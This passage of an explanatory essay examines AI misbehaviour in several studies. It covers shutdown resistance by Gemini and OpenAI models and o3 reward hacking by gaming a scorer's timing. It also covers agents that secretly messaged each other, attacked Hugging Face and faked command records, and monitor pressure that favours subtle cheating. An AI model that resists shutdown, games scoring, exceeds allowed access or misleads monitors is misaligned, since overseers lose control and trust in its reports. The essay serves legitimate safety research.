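OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, across 500 runs each. A true failure rate above 0.3 per cent is therefore unlikely, because even at 0.3 per cent the chance of seeing no failures in a thousand runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

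The 7 per cent figure overstates the resistance, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including saving the results or trying to submit them early.

Moving the shutdown to the end is the best test of a wish to survive. After submitting its answers, a model that only wanted to finish the problems would have no reason left to resist, while one that wanted to keep running would have as much reason as before. Gemini's written reasoning also fits a wish to finish the problems. When it failed to comply despite the instruction to allow a shutdown, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape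 room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume that the warning is part of the puzzle.

It is less clear why the clarified instructions worked, because they both put the shutdown first and told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem. The new prompt included the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes written no command at all, thinking that this was how to accept the shutdown. Putting the shutdown first can tell a confused model what the user wants, but it can also give a stronger order to a model that already knew this and cared more about the maths. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by asking the model, before it starts, which instruction it should follow if they conflict. If it answered correctly and still resisted, it had understood the instructions.

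Palisade's researchers largely agree that a survival drive does not explain the resistance well. One of them wrote this in the discussion under *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, and they have since accepted that something like a drive to complete tasks accounts for much of the behaviour. But they also report that some models still resisted when given Rajamanoharan and Nanda's exact instruction. In later work with a robot, Palisade found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than their own prompts. They take this as further evidence that small differences in wording matter a great deal.

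A reader of Palisade's post suggested that these models act as if a hidden grader were scoring them because they learned to reason on automatically graded problems. The reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that awarded points for the shutdown once the warning had appeared. After this change and some clearer wording, o3 and o4-mini resisted shutdown in none of 100 runs, and codex-mini resisted in one. Another reader pointed out that such a model might believe a grader was present, might want to satisfy a grader it knew was absent, or might want something else and act as if it were being graded in case it was. Convincing the model that nobody was grading it would stop this behaviour if the model was only being cautious, but not if it wanted to satisfy an absent grader.

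Critics argued that the reanalysis, in blaming unclear instructions, overlooked a more general cause. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so any capable model with a task has a reason to avoid shutdown, and a clear instruction outweighs that reason in only one situation. One of the researchers replied that the remedy depends on where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, a developer can add a rule that shutdown always comes first, but the rule may fail if training has given the model a goal that it carries into every conversation. The experiments don't test whether the rule would fail in that case, because the goal of solving maths problems came from the prompt.

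The evidence from Gemini, o3 and o4-mini suggests that these models resisted shutdown mainly to finish their task, but the experiments do not show whether they were confused about the task's priority or cared too much about it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist it when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. It accepts that there is evidence for the first claim, but notes that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

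### Cheating on a test and knowing it

Clearer instructions did much less to stop o3 cheating on programming tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program. o3's code found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and it prevented the scorer from measuring the real running time. Exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task is called *reward hacking*.

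METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. It did not simply answer "no" whenever it was asked, because on some other tasks it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. As with the grid agent's answers about walls, it may have considered the question only when METR asked. But it could work out what the user wanted, unlike earlier agents that exploited video games and could not work out what the designers intended.

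METR then added four different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when told that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent attempt, also found that o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task about speeding up a training script. But the effect of instructions may depend on the task. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios and found that the wording of the prompt mattered a lot.

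These results separate understanding from action, but they don't show whether o3 valued a high score or was repeating what had worked in training. METR points out that the model receives no reward for its score in these evaluations. The experiments on rats suggest testing this by telling o3 that nobody will look at the score and that a user will run the program directly. It should then stop cheating if it wants a high score and carry on if it cheats from habit. The prompt about helping scientists comes close to this test, but METR expected the model to see that the story was contrived.

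Sometimes an agent that cheats also misunderstands its situation. In one coding task, agents often tried to read the answers, although nobody had given them any. METR counted this as reward hacking because the agents had probably learned to look for answers during training. Telling them that there were no answers to find would have stopped these attempts, but they might have cheated in some other way.

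### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

The same problem arose on a much larger scale in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' reasoning and messages, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and less interested in stealing answers.

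In each exercise, the agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a program by exploiting one specified weakness. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct data without using the weakness. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. So they looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine, and hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face.

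METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the reasons each one gave. An agent could have several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
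| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both tags, so these counts don't show that the scorer mattered more than solutions. METR's AI agents also picked a main motive for each attacker, choosing the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' attempts for roughly 30 per cent. METR says the two motives were often ambiguous and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

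The agents could already produce the correct data, which is better evidence. If they had wanted only the correct data, they would have had no reason to attack anyone. Ward and colleagues test for intention in a similar way. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent still acts. In this case, though, nobody ran a controlled comparison, and some agents avoided looking at the correct data because they thought it would disqualify them.

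Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognized such behaviour as unintended. It found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally affected what the agents did. One refused to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher after a fellow agent objected.

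However, the agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents had obtained the data, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had. This false belief helps explain why they wanted information from Hugging Face, but not why they were willing to cheat.

Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, and wrote about helping their peers, so they did not care only about their own scores. They may have valued the others' success or taken requests from other agents as instructions. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate how training had contributed.

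### How far to trust written reasoning

METR's conclusion about the agents' motives depends heavily on what the agents wrote. Written reasoning is better evidence of what an agent knew than of why it acted. An agent that writes that an attack is out of scope has that information available. If it also gives a reason for going ahead, that reason may be why it acted, or it may have been one of several, like the drummer's wish to annoy his neighbour on the night before a concert.

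Explanations that models give afterwards are less reliable. Schlatter and colleagues couldn't see o3's chain of thought, so they asked the models to explain their actions. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, although its instructions said the opposite. Others said they had ignored the instruction to allow shutdown because it came from the user, whose instructions ranked below the developer's. But when the researchers moved this instruction to the developer's message, the models resisted more often, so the explanation was probably made up.

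METR had better results with reasoning that o3 wrote before it acted. OpenAI ran METR's classifier for signs of reward hacking on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others. In the flagged cases, the hidden reasoning closely matched the plans o3 described in its output. But a classifier that reads the reasoning is most likely to flag cases where the reasoning mentions cheating, so these cases can't show how often o3 cheats without writing about it.

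The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard to mislead the scorer about their actions, but were surprisingly open in their chains of thought. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked records of commands, all of which appeared to be small tests. METR isn't sure why the agents reasoned so openly, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Where an agent had faked a command, its reasoning could be a better guide to what it had done than the record of its actions.

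An investigator also has to trust whoever or whatever reads the agent's reasoning. METR had too much text to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. Its scans found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but METR warns that they could have missed stronger examples.

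The best way to test an agent's stated reason for its behaviour is to remove the circumstance it cites and see whether the behaviour continues. If an agent says it is still attacking because its task is impossible and its peers are joining in, an experimenter can give it a solvable task or hide the other agents' messages. METR couldn't try this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access even for its own researchers.

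### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a developer mistakes a bad motive for a misunderstanding, the fix may stop one harmful act but leave the agent just as willing to commit others. Suppose OpenAI had told the agents truthfully that the scorer wouldn't check how they obtained the data. They would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could still have cheated by submitting the data they already had, and OpenAI would have seen a good score and no attack.

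The opposite mistake can also be dangerous. A developer who believed that Gemini resisted shutdown because it wanted to survive might try to train that wish out of it and leave the conflict between its instructions unresolved. The same conflict could cause harm in another agent that has no wish to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda see the shutdown results mainly as evidence of *accident risk*, meaning harm from ambiguous instructions that neither the user nor the model intended. They don't regard their clarified prompt as a general cure, and expect that resistance could return in a different environment.

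Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can make the problem harder to see. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1 point, a detected one loses 1, and honest work on an impossible task earns 0. If the monitor catches 80 per cent of obvious cheats and 10 per cent of subtle ones, the average rewards are

obvious cheating: 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

subtle cheating: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

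Training would then favour subtle cheating over both obvious cheating and honesty. METR cites some evidence that strong training pressure does teach models to get around a monitor. METR also worries that a model could learn to leave its bad motives out of its reasoning, which would deprive investigators of evidence they rely on. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, so that cheating is no longer rewarded.

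After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for investigations that go beyond what the agents did and thought. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its causes. METR examined neither question during its six days at OpenAI, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
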